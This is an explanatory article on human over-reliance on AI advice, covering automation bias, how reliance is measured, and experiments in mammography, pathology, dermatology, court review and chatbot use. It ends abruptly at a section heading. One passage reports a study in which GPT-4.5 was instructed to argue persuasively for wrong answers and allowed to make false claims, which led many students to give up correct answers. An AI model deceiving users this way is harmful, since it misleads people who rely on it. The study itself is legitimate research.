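# Over-reliance on AI recommendations and the amplification of errors between people and AI systems

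## What over-reliance is and how an error can circulate

People in breast cancer screening, lending and other fields now make many decisions with an AI system's recommendation in front of them. Over-reliance means accepting such a recommendation when it is wrong. AI systems also learn from data produced by people, some of whom could see a machine's output as they worked. A mistake can therefore pass from people to a machine and back to people, and it can grow along the way.

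In a hypothetical example, a travel website wants software that spots fake hotel reviews. It first pays people to read ten thousand reviews and give each one a *label* of genuine or fake. The readers do decent work, but they distrust clumsy English slightly more than they should, so they label a few hundred honest reviews by guests writing in a second language as fake. A model trained on these labels cannot distinguish the mistaken ones from the correct ones, so it learns to treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, and it may give that sign more weight than the readers did. Researchers call a growth in systematic error between the data and the model's outputs *bias amplification*.

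The website's moderators now see the model's verdict beside each new review. Because they are busy and the verdict is usually right, they confirm most of what they see. The website stores their decisions, and a year later its engineers fit the model again on the accumulated data (*retraining*). That data contains the old error, which the moderators have now approved. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the data that it or its successor later learns from.

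Any of these four steps can fail. The readers' mistakes may not lean in the same direction, which leaves the model little to pick up. The model may give the misleading cue almost no weight. Moderators who deal with foreign guests every day may overrule the model. And the engineers may retrain only on reviews checked against booking records, a *ground truth* independent of both the moderators and the model. Showing that the loop closes therefore requires evidence for each step. An experiment in which moderators accept bad verdicts is not enough, and neither is one in which a model copies its labellers' prejudice.

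### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Under-reliance is the opposite of over-reliance and means rejecting the system's output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations so rarely help people use AI advice well, gives this as one common definition and adds that the literature has not defined the term well.

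Studies define over-reliance differently, which affects the rates they report. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person first had the right answer and then gave it up for the system's wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a person's overall record, so that someone over-relies if they accept a larger share of recommendations than the share that is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten counted every accepted wrong recommendation, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured how far the technology sways people for better or worse. Below, over-reliance means any case in which a person accepts a wrong output, unless a study's own definition differs.

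All of these definitions concern behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's actual accuracy. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own reports of reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

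One explanation of over-reliance is *automation bias*, a tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of error that follow from it. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, as when a moderator deletes an honest review because the model flagged it. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a moderator leaves a crude fake online because the model didn't flag it. Accepting a wrong recommendation is not always a sign of automation bias, since a moderator may check the review carefully, find no evidence against the model's verdict and still be wrong.

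Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all of a system's errors are random and the system is better than the person on average, the person does best by always following it, even though over-reliance is then 100%. But if somebody later uses those decisions as training labels, the labels will include every one of the system's errors, which can make them bad training data.

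### How researchers measure it

Most experiments on the subject use a *judge-advisor design*. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it to study how people consult one another. AI researchers later replaced the human advisor with a machine. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice, and may then change the answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used two or more steps of this sort.

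For questions with a fixed set of answers, the simplest measure is the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. If a participant initially disagrees with the system on 40 questions and adopts its answer on 12 of them, the switch fraction is 30%.

For numerical estimates they use the *weight of advice*. With *A* for the first answer, *R* for the recommendation and *B* for the final answer, the formula is

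weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*).

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears "200" from an adviser and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of zero means the person kept their first guess, and a weight of one means they adopted the advice completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean weight in judge-advisor studies at 0.3, so people usually favour their own judgement over the adviser's. But the mean would also be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice outright and the other seven ignored it. Soll and Larrick have warned that an average can give a false impression of steady compromise when people are mixing strategies.

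Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. A switch fraction of 30% is excellent if the system was wrong in the other 70% of disagreements, but poor if it was right in all of them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of disagreement separately. When the person was initially wrong and the system was right, they compute the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer (*relative AI reliance*). When the person was initially right and the system was wrong, they compute the share in which the person kept their answer (*relative self-reliance*). They exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because there is no way to tell whether the advice had any effect.

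The researchers tried the two measures on a real version of the travel website's problem. Two hundred people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, first alone and then with a model's verdict. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd-workers had written those to order. The model was usually right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict kept their answer in 72% of the cases where they had been right and the model wrong. They switched to the model's answer in only 30% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Under-reliance was the larger failing in this experiment, but because the model was wrong so often by design, the figures are a better measure of how well people tell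 good verdicts from bad than of how often either failing occurs at work.

As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real decisions don't include the independent first answer that the two-step judge-advisor design requires, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the person opens the case. People who have just committed to an answer may also cling to it. If they do, the design will make people look more independent than they are when they see the recommendation first.

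### One thousand cases

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, a system recommends an answer in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A human reviewer sees every recommendation and makes the final decision. The reviewer follows 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overrules the other 40, which produces the right answer because there are only two options. Of the 900 correct recommendations, the reviewer accepts 855 and rejects 45.

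People accept 60 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%. They reject 45 of its 900 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. Their final decisions are right in 855 + 40 = 895 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 89.5%. The system alone would have reached 90%.

The reviewer can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones to some degree, rejecting 40% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the correct ones. Under a formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, someone who also accepted 915 recommendations, but chose them at random, would be right 83.2% of the time on average. However, a person improves on the system only when their useful rejections outnumber their needless ones. This reviewer makes 40 useful rejections among the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 needless ones among the 900 correct ones. The results are therefore slightly worse than the system's own, because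 correct recommendations are so much more common that even a low rate of needless rejection produces more errors than the reviewer fixes.

Other reviewers could finish with exactly the same accuracy.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Correct advice rejected (of 900) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60 | 45 | 60% | 5% | 89.5% |
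| A near-automatic approver | 100 | 5 | 100% | 0.6% | 89.5% |
| A keen sceptic | 0 | 105 | 0% | 11.7% | 89.5% |

Overall accuracy does not reveal over-reliance. An organisation that audits only the share of correct decisions could not tell these three people apart, though one catches every error the system makes and another catches none. Schoeffer and colleagues use a smaller example to show how much accuracy can vary even when the number of accepted recommendations stays the same. If a system is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its recommendations, the person may get four, six, eight or ten decisions right, depending on which seven they accept.

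Each reviewer in the table leaves 105 wrong decisions, but the two sets have different effects if they become labels for training the next model. The approver's set contains 100 of the old model's own mistakes and five new ones, so it reinforces the old model's errors. The sceptic's set contains 105 mistakes that the old model never made. These might do harm of another kind, but they do not pass on the original errors.

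An over-reliance rate of 60% is within the range found in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants failed to override about 60% of the wrong advice they received. They overrode it in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hotel-review participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 28% of cases, but part of the gap may come from how the rates are calculated, since Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases that people would have got wrong unaided.

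### Where the ideas came from

Concern about people who supervise machines long predates today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where designers had automated the routine work and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that such automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator has to step in at the hardest moments, using skills they have had little chance to practice.

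The first experiments on automation bias came from aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that volunteers who had only their instruments responded to events far more often than those with the aid. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays, using scenarios where both omission and commission errors were possible. Another study from this period, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without a decision aid, and attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where the automation did not fail. This matches the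 thousand-case pattern, in which an aid helps on ordinary cases and does harm on exceptional ones, and the average obscures both effects.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. This distinction made it harder to assume that more use was always progress.

Later studies of how people respond to algorithms had mixed results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. These results are partly compatible, because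 the first depends on people seeing the algorithm err. Some conflict remains, however, since *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites evidence that people move less towards advice described as "statistical" than towards the same advice described as "human". People probably have no general attitude to algorithms, and their response depends on the task, how the adviser is described and what they have seen it get wrong. Neither aversion nor appreciation amounts to under- or over-reliance, which also depends on the quality of the advice. A person who strongly favours algorithms does not over-rely on one that makes no mistakes.

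Most evidence on whether people accept wrong output comes from controlled experiments with conventional recommendation systems and, more recently, chatbots. In other experiments, researchers train models on flawed human judgements or on machine output, and some follow an error from people to a model and back. Mathematical models simulate more rounds of this cycle than a laboratory can run. Evidence about what happens outside the laboratory comes from observing systems in use and from documented cases, while trials of remedies provide evidence about what might help.

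## Experiments in which people review a system's recommendation

In many hospitals and offices, a system proposes an answer and a person must approve it. Experimenters can recreate this arrangement with some deliberately wrong proposals, so they know when the person should object.

### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers showed a suggested grade from a purported AI system beside each image, which let them decide when the suggestion would be wrong. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

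Inexperienced radiologists graded mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

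The higher figure in each pair is accuracy with correct advice, not accuracy without advice, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure only the harm done by bad advice. The researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared their results with radiologists reading unaided. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If they would have graded only 30% correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 10 points, and the rest of the gap came from the help that correct suggestions gave.

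The ten training cases also gave readers good reason to trust the system, because all ten of its suggestions were correct. If a reader began with no opinion of the system and could tell that these suggestions were correct, a standard estimate of its accuracy (Laplace's rule of succession) would be 11/12, or about 92%. Its accuracy then fell to 70% on the next 40 cases. A system that is 70% accurate has less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right.

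An error rate of 30% gives researchers enough wrong suggestions to analyse, but readers saw far more bad advice than they would from a tool that rarely fails. The overall harm in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to harm in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes findings from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that they suggest a hypothesis but don't establish the size of the effect.

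In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false alarms probably caused most of the errors that inexperienced readers made with the AI. But a rating above the minimum may only express some doubt, and with so few readers, one or two people could account for the differences between the groups.

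A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes research in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also fixated on the cancers less often and for less time. Their misses resemble omission errors.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

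Other studies of medical staff report much lower rates of over-reliance, and some seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different denominators to calculate these rates.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen, giving 560 assisted estimates in total. The AI was a working model that the researchers had trained on only one of the study's three image collections, so its mistakes arose naturally.

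The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 cases, a participant whose unaided estimate was right gave a wrong one with the AI. In 29 cases, the AI's advice led a participant to correct a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%, which they compared with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

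Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had plenty of time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Both results can hold because only estimates that cross the 25% line count as switches. A move from 24% to 26% counts, but a move from 60% to 50% does not, even though it can reduce the error by 10 percentage points.

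The AI may not have caused all 38 harmful switches. People who estimate cell percentages by eye would probably give slightly different answers two weeks later even without help, and some of those answers would change from right to wrong by chance. A control group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many, and also how much of the overall improvement came from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

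Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that people gave up right answers for wrong ones even less often. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, 223 dermatologists gave a rating on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate (it was right on 19 images and wrong on five), but they hardly used it, and their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. They switched to the right answer in 10% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and gave up the right answer in 14% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

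Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Their 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians, came from an online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each case. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Those figures count 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding those responses, the rates are 52% and 13%.

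Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the participants' expertise and the type of task may explain why their result differs from the dermatologists' low reliance. But the two papers' rates cover different cases. Küper and colleagues used a two-step design and counted only cases in which the dermatologist and the AI disagreed at first. The nurses and physicians never gave a first answer, so their 50% includes recommendations that would have matched their own mistaken diagnosis.

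The relation between the possible rates is simple:

harmful switches per decision = share of cases in which the system is wrong × share of those in which the person was right at first × share of *those* in which the person gives up the right answer.

Küper and colleagues published enough counts to calculate each term. The AI was wrong in 1,115 of 5,352 decisions (20.8%), the dermatologist had first been right in 569 of those (51.0%), and the dermatologist then gave up the right answer in 82 of the 569 (14.4%). Multiplying the three percentages gives 1.5%, which is the rate of such mistakes among all decisions, the measure used in the pathology study. The rate is 14.4% among the 569 decisions in which such a mistake was possible. The dermatologists also kept a wrong answer in 543 cases in which the AI was wrong, so 625 of the 1,115 wrong recommendations (56%) were followed by a wrong final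 answer.

| Study | Harmful switches, of all assisted decisions | Harmful switches, of cases where the person was right and the system wrong | Wrong final answers, of all wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (Rosbach and colleagues) | 6.8% | unknown | unknown |
| Dermatology (Küper and colleagues) | 1.5% | 14.4% | 56% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | no first answer | no first answer | 50% |
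| Mammography, inexperienced (Dratsch and colleagues) | no first answer | no first answer | 80% |
| Mammography, very experienced (Dratsch and colleagues) | no first answer | no first answer | 55% |

The dermatologists did slightly worse than the nurses on the only measure the two studies share. The comparison is rough. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as incorrect, so some of the dermatologists' "wrong" answers reflected doubt rather than agreement with the AI. The nurses could also reject a recommendation without knowing the right diagnosis. Still, the comparison largely removes the apparent contrast between specialists who resist bad advice and nurses who accept half of it.

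The pathology study's 7% is low partly because its denominator includes every case in which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the 25% line in 30% of the estimates, and participants had initially been right in 60% of those, there would have been about 101 opportunities for a harmful switch, and the 38 switches would be a rate of 38%. The 30% and 60% are invented, but they show that people could give in to wrong advice quite often and still produce a rate of 7% per decision. The hotel-review experiment's 28% rate uses the same kind of denominator as the dermatologists' 14.4% and is about twice as high.

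### Gains and losses together

A study of court work measured both what people lose and what they gain by following a system's recommendations, whereas a rate of over-reliance covers only the losses.

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the plaintiff by *default judgment* after checking that the claim meets certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted such a judgment. They found that 4% contained defects that should have prevented any judgment. They then built a language-model assistant that checks seven requirements and cites the relevant passages in the case file.

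Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were assigned at random to review cases with or without the assistant. Averaged over the seven requirements, students were correct about 88% of the time without the assistant and about 94% of the time with it. The assistant alone scored about 93%. Students who used it also spent 26% less time on each requirement.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted the assistant's mistakes that assisted students accepted but unassisted students avoided. They also counted the correct recommendations that assisted students accepted in cases that unassisted students got wrong. The gains from correct recommendations exceeded the losses from accepted mistakes, and assisted students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Because the study compared different people, it cannot show that any one student abandoned a right answer. One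 advantage over the two-step design is that nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation.

Much of the improvement came from fewer needless objections to valid cases. The effect on finding defects is less certain because there were few defects to find. Assisted students detected 94% of the 18 cases in which the plaintiff's request did not match the original complaint, compared with 61% for unassisted students. Assisted students did slightly worse on errors in the debtor's address (63% against 68%), but the difference was one case in 19. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four.

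This favourable result is fairly typical of comparisons with unaided people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and classed the findings of 121 as positive. It cautions against treating that share as an estimate of effectiveness, because the studies measured very different outcomes, including whether users liked the system.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. The combination also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person alone was better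 than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

These reviews are compatible. If a person scores 70%, a system 90% and the two together 80%, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Strong and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies that found the same pattern. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the combination seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The law students working with the assistant did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements, though by only one to three percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the advantage over the assistant statistically significant.

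*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, pools five studies and reports an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18) for the association between incorrect advice and incorrect readings. If radiologists were right 80% of the time with correct advice, an odds ratio of that size would mean they were right about 45% of the time with incorrect advice.

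The estimate has the same problem as the mammogram experiment, which is one of its five studies. The poster gives an odds ratio of 15.57 for the inexperienced readers in that experiment, close to the result of comparing 79.7% with 19.8%. At least in that case, the ratio compares incorrect advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so it combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. The confidence interval is also so wide that the typical effect could be moderate or very large.

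AI support can still improve overall results when the system is mostly right, as a trial in actual screening shows. Sánchez describes MASAI, which randomised more than 100,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure how often radiologists followed the AI into a mistake. They may have done so regularly, with the extra cancers found outweighing the harm.

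### What moves the rate

**Expertise** offered some protection in both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments, and a comparison across studies of skin lesions suggests the same. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 survey of 50 general practitioners, only 10% correctly disagreed with a fictitious AI tool when it was wrong. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists ended with the right answer in 44% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

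But experienced people may simply be less willing to take advice. The more experienced dermatologists switched less often to wrong answers, but also less often to right ones. Those with more than five years' experience gained no more from the AI than those with less. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that experienced participants gave the AI's estimates less weight, which helps only when the estimates are bad. Switching rates also vary within a profession. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an earlier survey, dermatologists who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in 46% of cases, compared with 10% for Küper and colleagues' participants. The response scale may explain part of that gap, since someone using a slider can move towards the AI's answer without moving far enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

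**Difficulty of checking** probably matters at least as much. The assistant for default judgments was most useful where a student would otherwise have searched many pages for a date or an amount. Once it had quoted the passage, the student could confirm it in seconds. A pathologist who doubts an AI's estimate of 30% tumour cells can check it only by counting the cells, which is too slow for routine work. In the nursing study, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but the difference was smaller on the cases they found hard, which is tentative evidence of the same effect. Trials of remedies would need to test whether a system's explanations can make checking easier.

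When a system is seldom wrong, people have fewer chances to accept its errors, but they may be more likely to accept each one. Choudhury and colleagues cite an experiment by Kahr and colleagues in which participants relied more on advice from a more accurate model. If the same is true at work, experiments with error rates of 30% or 50% overstate how many errors people accept and understate how likely they are to accept any given error.

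A series of correct recommendations does not always make people careless, however. Both versions of the nursing study opened with four correct recommendations followed by a wrong one. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the wrong one, slightly below the average for wrong recommendations. Their trust ratings also dropped on that case before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, which means many of them had already noticed a problem. Four cases may be too few to build much confidence, or this error may have been easy to spot.

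**Workload** has a less certain effect. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants made 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates in each condition, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time, which would explain the larger errors. However, 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference in frequency, and the errors varied so widely that the difference in size could be due to chance.

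In the nursing study, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 189 of 374 wrong recommendations, and those without a limit accepted 185 of 374. The two groups saw different cases, so this is weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. Neither experiment reproduced the conditions at the end of a long shift. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a pathology department usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a time limit on each image.

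### When deference is reasonable

People who follow a wrong recommendation may not have made a mistake in reasoning, although the word "bias" implies that they have. When a system is the better judge and its errors are hard to spot, nearly always following it can be the most accurate policy.

On a task with two possible answers, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should overrule the system only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the system is right 93% of the time, the odds in its favour are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, before the reviewer looks at the case. To justify overruling it, the reviewer needs to find a warning sign that is over 13 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system is right 70% of the time, the sign needs to be only about 2.3 times as likely.

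Even a perfectly rational reviewer will let through a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves, because weak warning signs no longer justify an objection. An over-reliance rate of 60% doesn't by itself show that reviewers reasoned badly, because that also depends on how good the system was and what they could have noticed.

The dermatologists would have done better by deferring to the AI more often. They and the AI initially disagreed in 1,953 cases, and the AI was right in 1,384 of them, or 71%. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have been right 79% of the time instead of 65%. They rejected its answer correctly 487 times and incorrectly 1,245 times. They knew how accurate the AI was but received no feedback on their own accuracy until the end, so they could not tell that it was more accurate than they were.

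Even the mammogram experiment gives the argument some support. If the published percentages describe the 40 test cases, inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of them correctly. They would have reached 70% by copying every suggestion. They lost accuracy by following wrong suggestions, but they also departed from correct ones about a fifth of the time. Very experienced radiologists scored about 71%, only about one percentage point better than copying every suggestion.

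In the nursing study, by contrast, always following the AI would have been a poor policy, because it was right in only 48% of cases. The participants made the right decision in 66%. Although they accepted half of the wrong recommendations, they rejected the other 374, and they rejected only 112 correct ones. Human review thus improved greatly on the system in the study with the most worrying headline figure, mainly because the system was so often wrong.

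Deference is harder to justify when some errors do more harm than others. If wrongly accepting an "all clear" on a mammogram is ten times as harmful as wrongly questioning it, the reviewer should object whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The threshold would be one in two if both mistakes were equally harmful. When 7% of a system's all-clears are wrong, even a slight warning sign is enough to raise the chance of an error above 9%. A reviewer who still defers because the system is "usually right" is minimising the number of errors rather than the harm they cause.

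A reviewer also needs to know how accurate the system is on the kind of case at hand. The radiologists formed an impression of the system from the first ten mammograms that the next 40 did not bear out. Rosbach and colleagues' model was trained on one collection of images and was less reliable on others, so its accuracy on the first collection would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. An average accuracy high enough to justify deferring to the system on ordinary cases can still badly mislead reviewers about unusual ones.

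The argument also depends on people looking at the case before they decide to defer, and the eye-tracking results suggest that some of them look less. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and decides that the AI is more likely to be right has weighed the evidence, perhaps correctly. If the radiologist never looks at the shadow because the AI did not mark it, that is much closer to automation bias as researchers define it. Researchers cannot distinguish the two if they record only the final answer.

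A hospital or court that requires human review usually wants the reviewer to catch the system's errors. If the reviewer's best policy is to agree almost every time, the organisation pays for a reviewer but gets roughly the accuracy of the system alone, and it may still believe that it has a safeguard. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not solve this, because without better evidence about individual cases they would reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

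## Experiments with advice from chatbots

Most of the systems in the experiments above gave a grade, a percentage or a verdict, and reviewers had to judge from the case itself whether to believe it. A chatbot also gives reasons, and someone who doubts its answer can ask why or raise an objection. The reasons might help people tell good advice from bad, but they might also make bad advice more convincing, because a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) can write fluently in support of a wrong answer.

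Chatbots also differ from other recommendation systems in that their answers depend partly on what the user has typed, which may include the user's own mistake. A mammography tool, for example, produces the same grade whatever the radiologist thinks of the image.

### How people learn whether to trust an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. About half then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and answered those five again. The rest saw only a one-line message naming an answer.

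The researchers chose which answer the assistant would support and allowed the model to make false claims. For the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Some students were shown the correct answer after each question (feedback) and others were not. On the fifth question, the assistant always supported a wrong answer. This was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

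The table gives the share of students who then gave up their right answer.

| | Conversation, assistant previously right | Conversation, assistant previously wrong | One-line message, previously right | One-line message, previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

Among students who got no feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. During the first four questions, these students had resisted wrong arguments more often than right ones, so some must have noticed a weakness at the time, but they didn't carry that doubt over to the last question.

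Feedback cut the share of people who followed the previously wrong assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised the share who followed the previously right one from 38% to 67%. Feedback thus protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but makes them more likely to follow a rare mistake by one that is usually right.

The students in the 67% group had good reason to change their minds. They had seen the assistant get all four of its answers right, and had learned that two of their own four answers were wrong, although they had felt confident about them. Judging by that record, the assistant was more likely to be right than they were, even when they felt sure of an answer.

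The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question on which the student felt unsure. The assistant argued against the student's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With feedback, 95% of students switched if the assistant had been right every time before, and 61% switched even if it had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Some would have switched anyway, since Jones and colleagues put the chance rate in the first experiment at about 40%. Still, trust seems to have started high and fallen only when students saw the assistant make mistakes.

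The rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because GPT-4.5 had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, which an ordinary chatbot does not have when it makes a mistake.

People may also respond too weakly to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written instruction. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each success.

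The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Its value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants bid 18 cents less than the tool was worth after one error and 4 cents less after five, so they undervalued a good tool much more than a bad one. But a low bid may reflect a dislike of gambling, or doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

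AI systems sometimes fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance, although Anthis and colleagues had expected the simple failures to discourage people more. People are most likely to notice errors on easy tasks without help. If those errors don't make them especially wary, they may go on trusting the tool on harder tasks, where they cannot check it. An effect of a few cents remains possible, though, and participants' general expectations of AI worsened slightly more after errors on easy tasks.

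### Whether reasons help people spot bad advice

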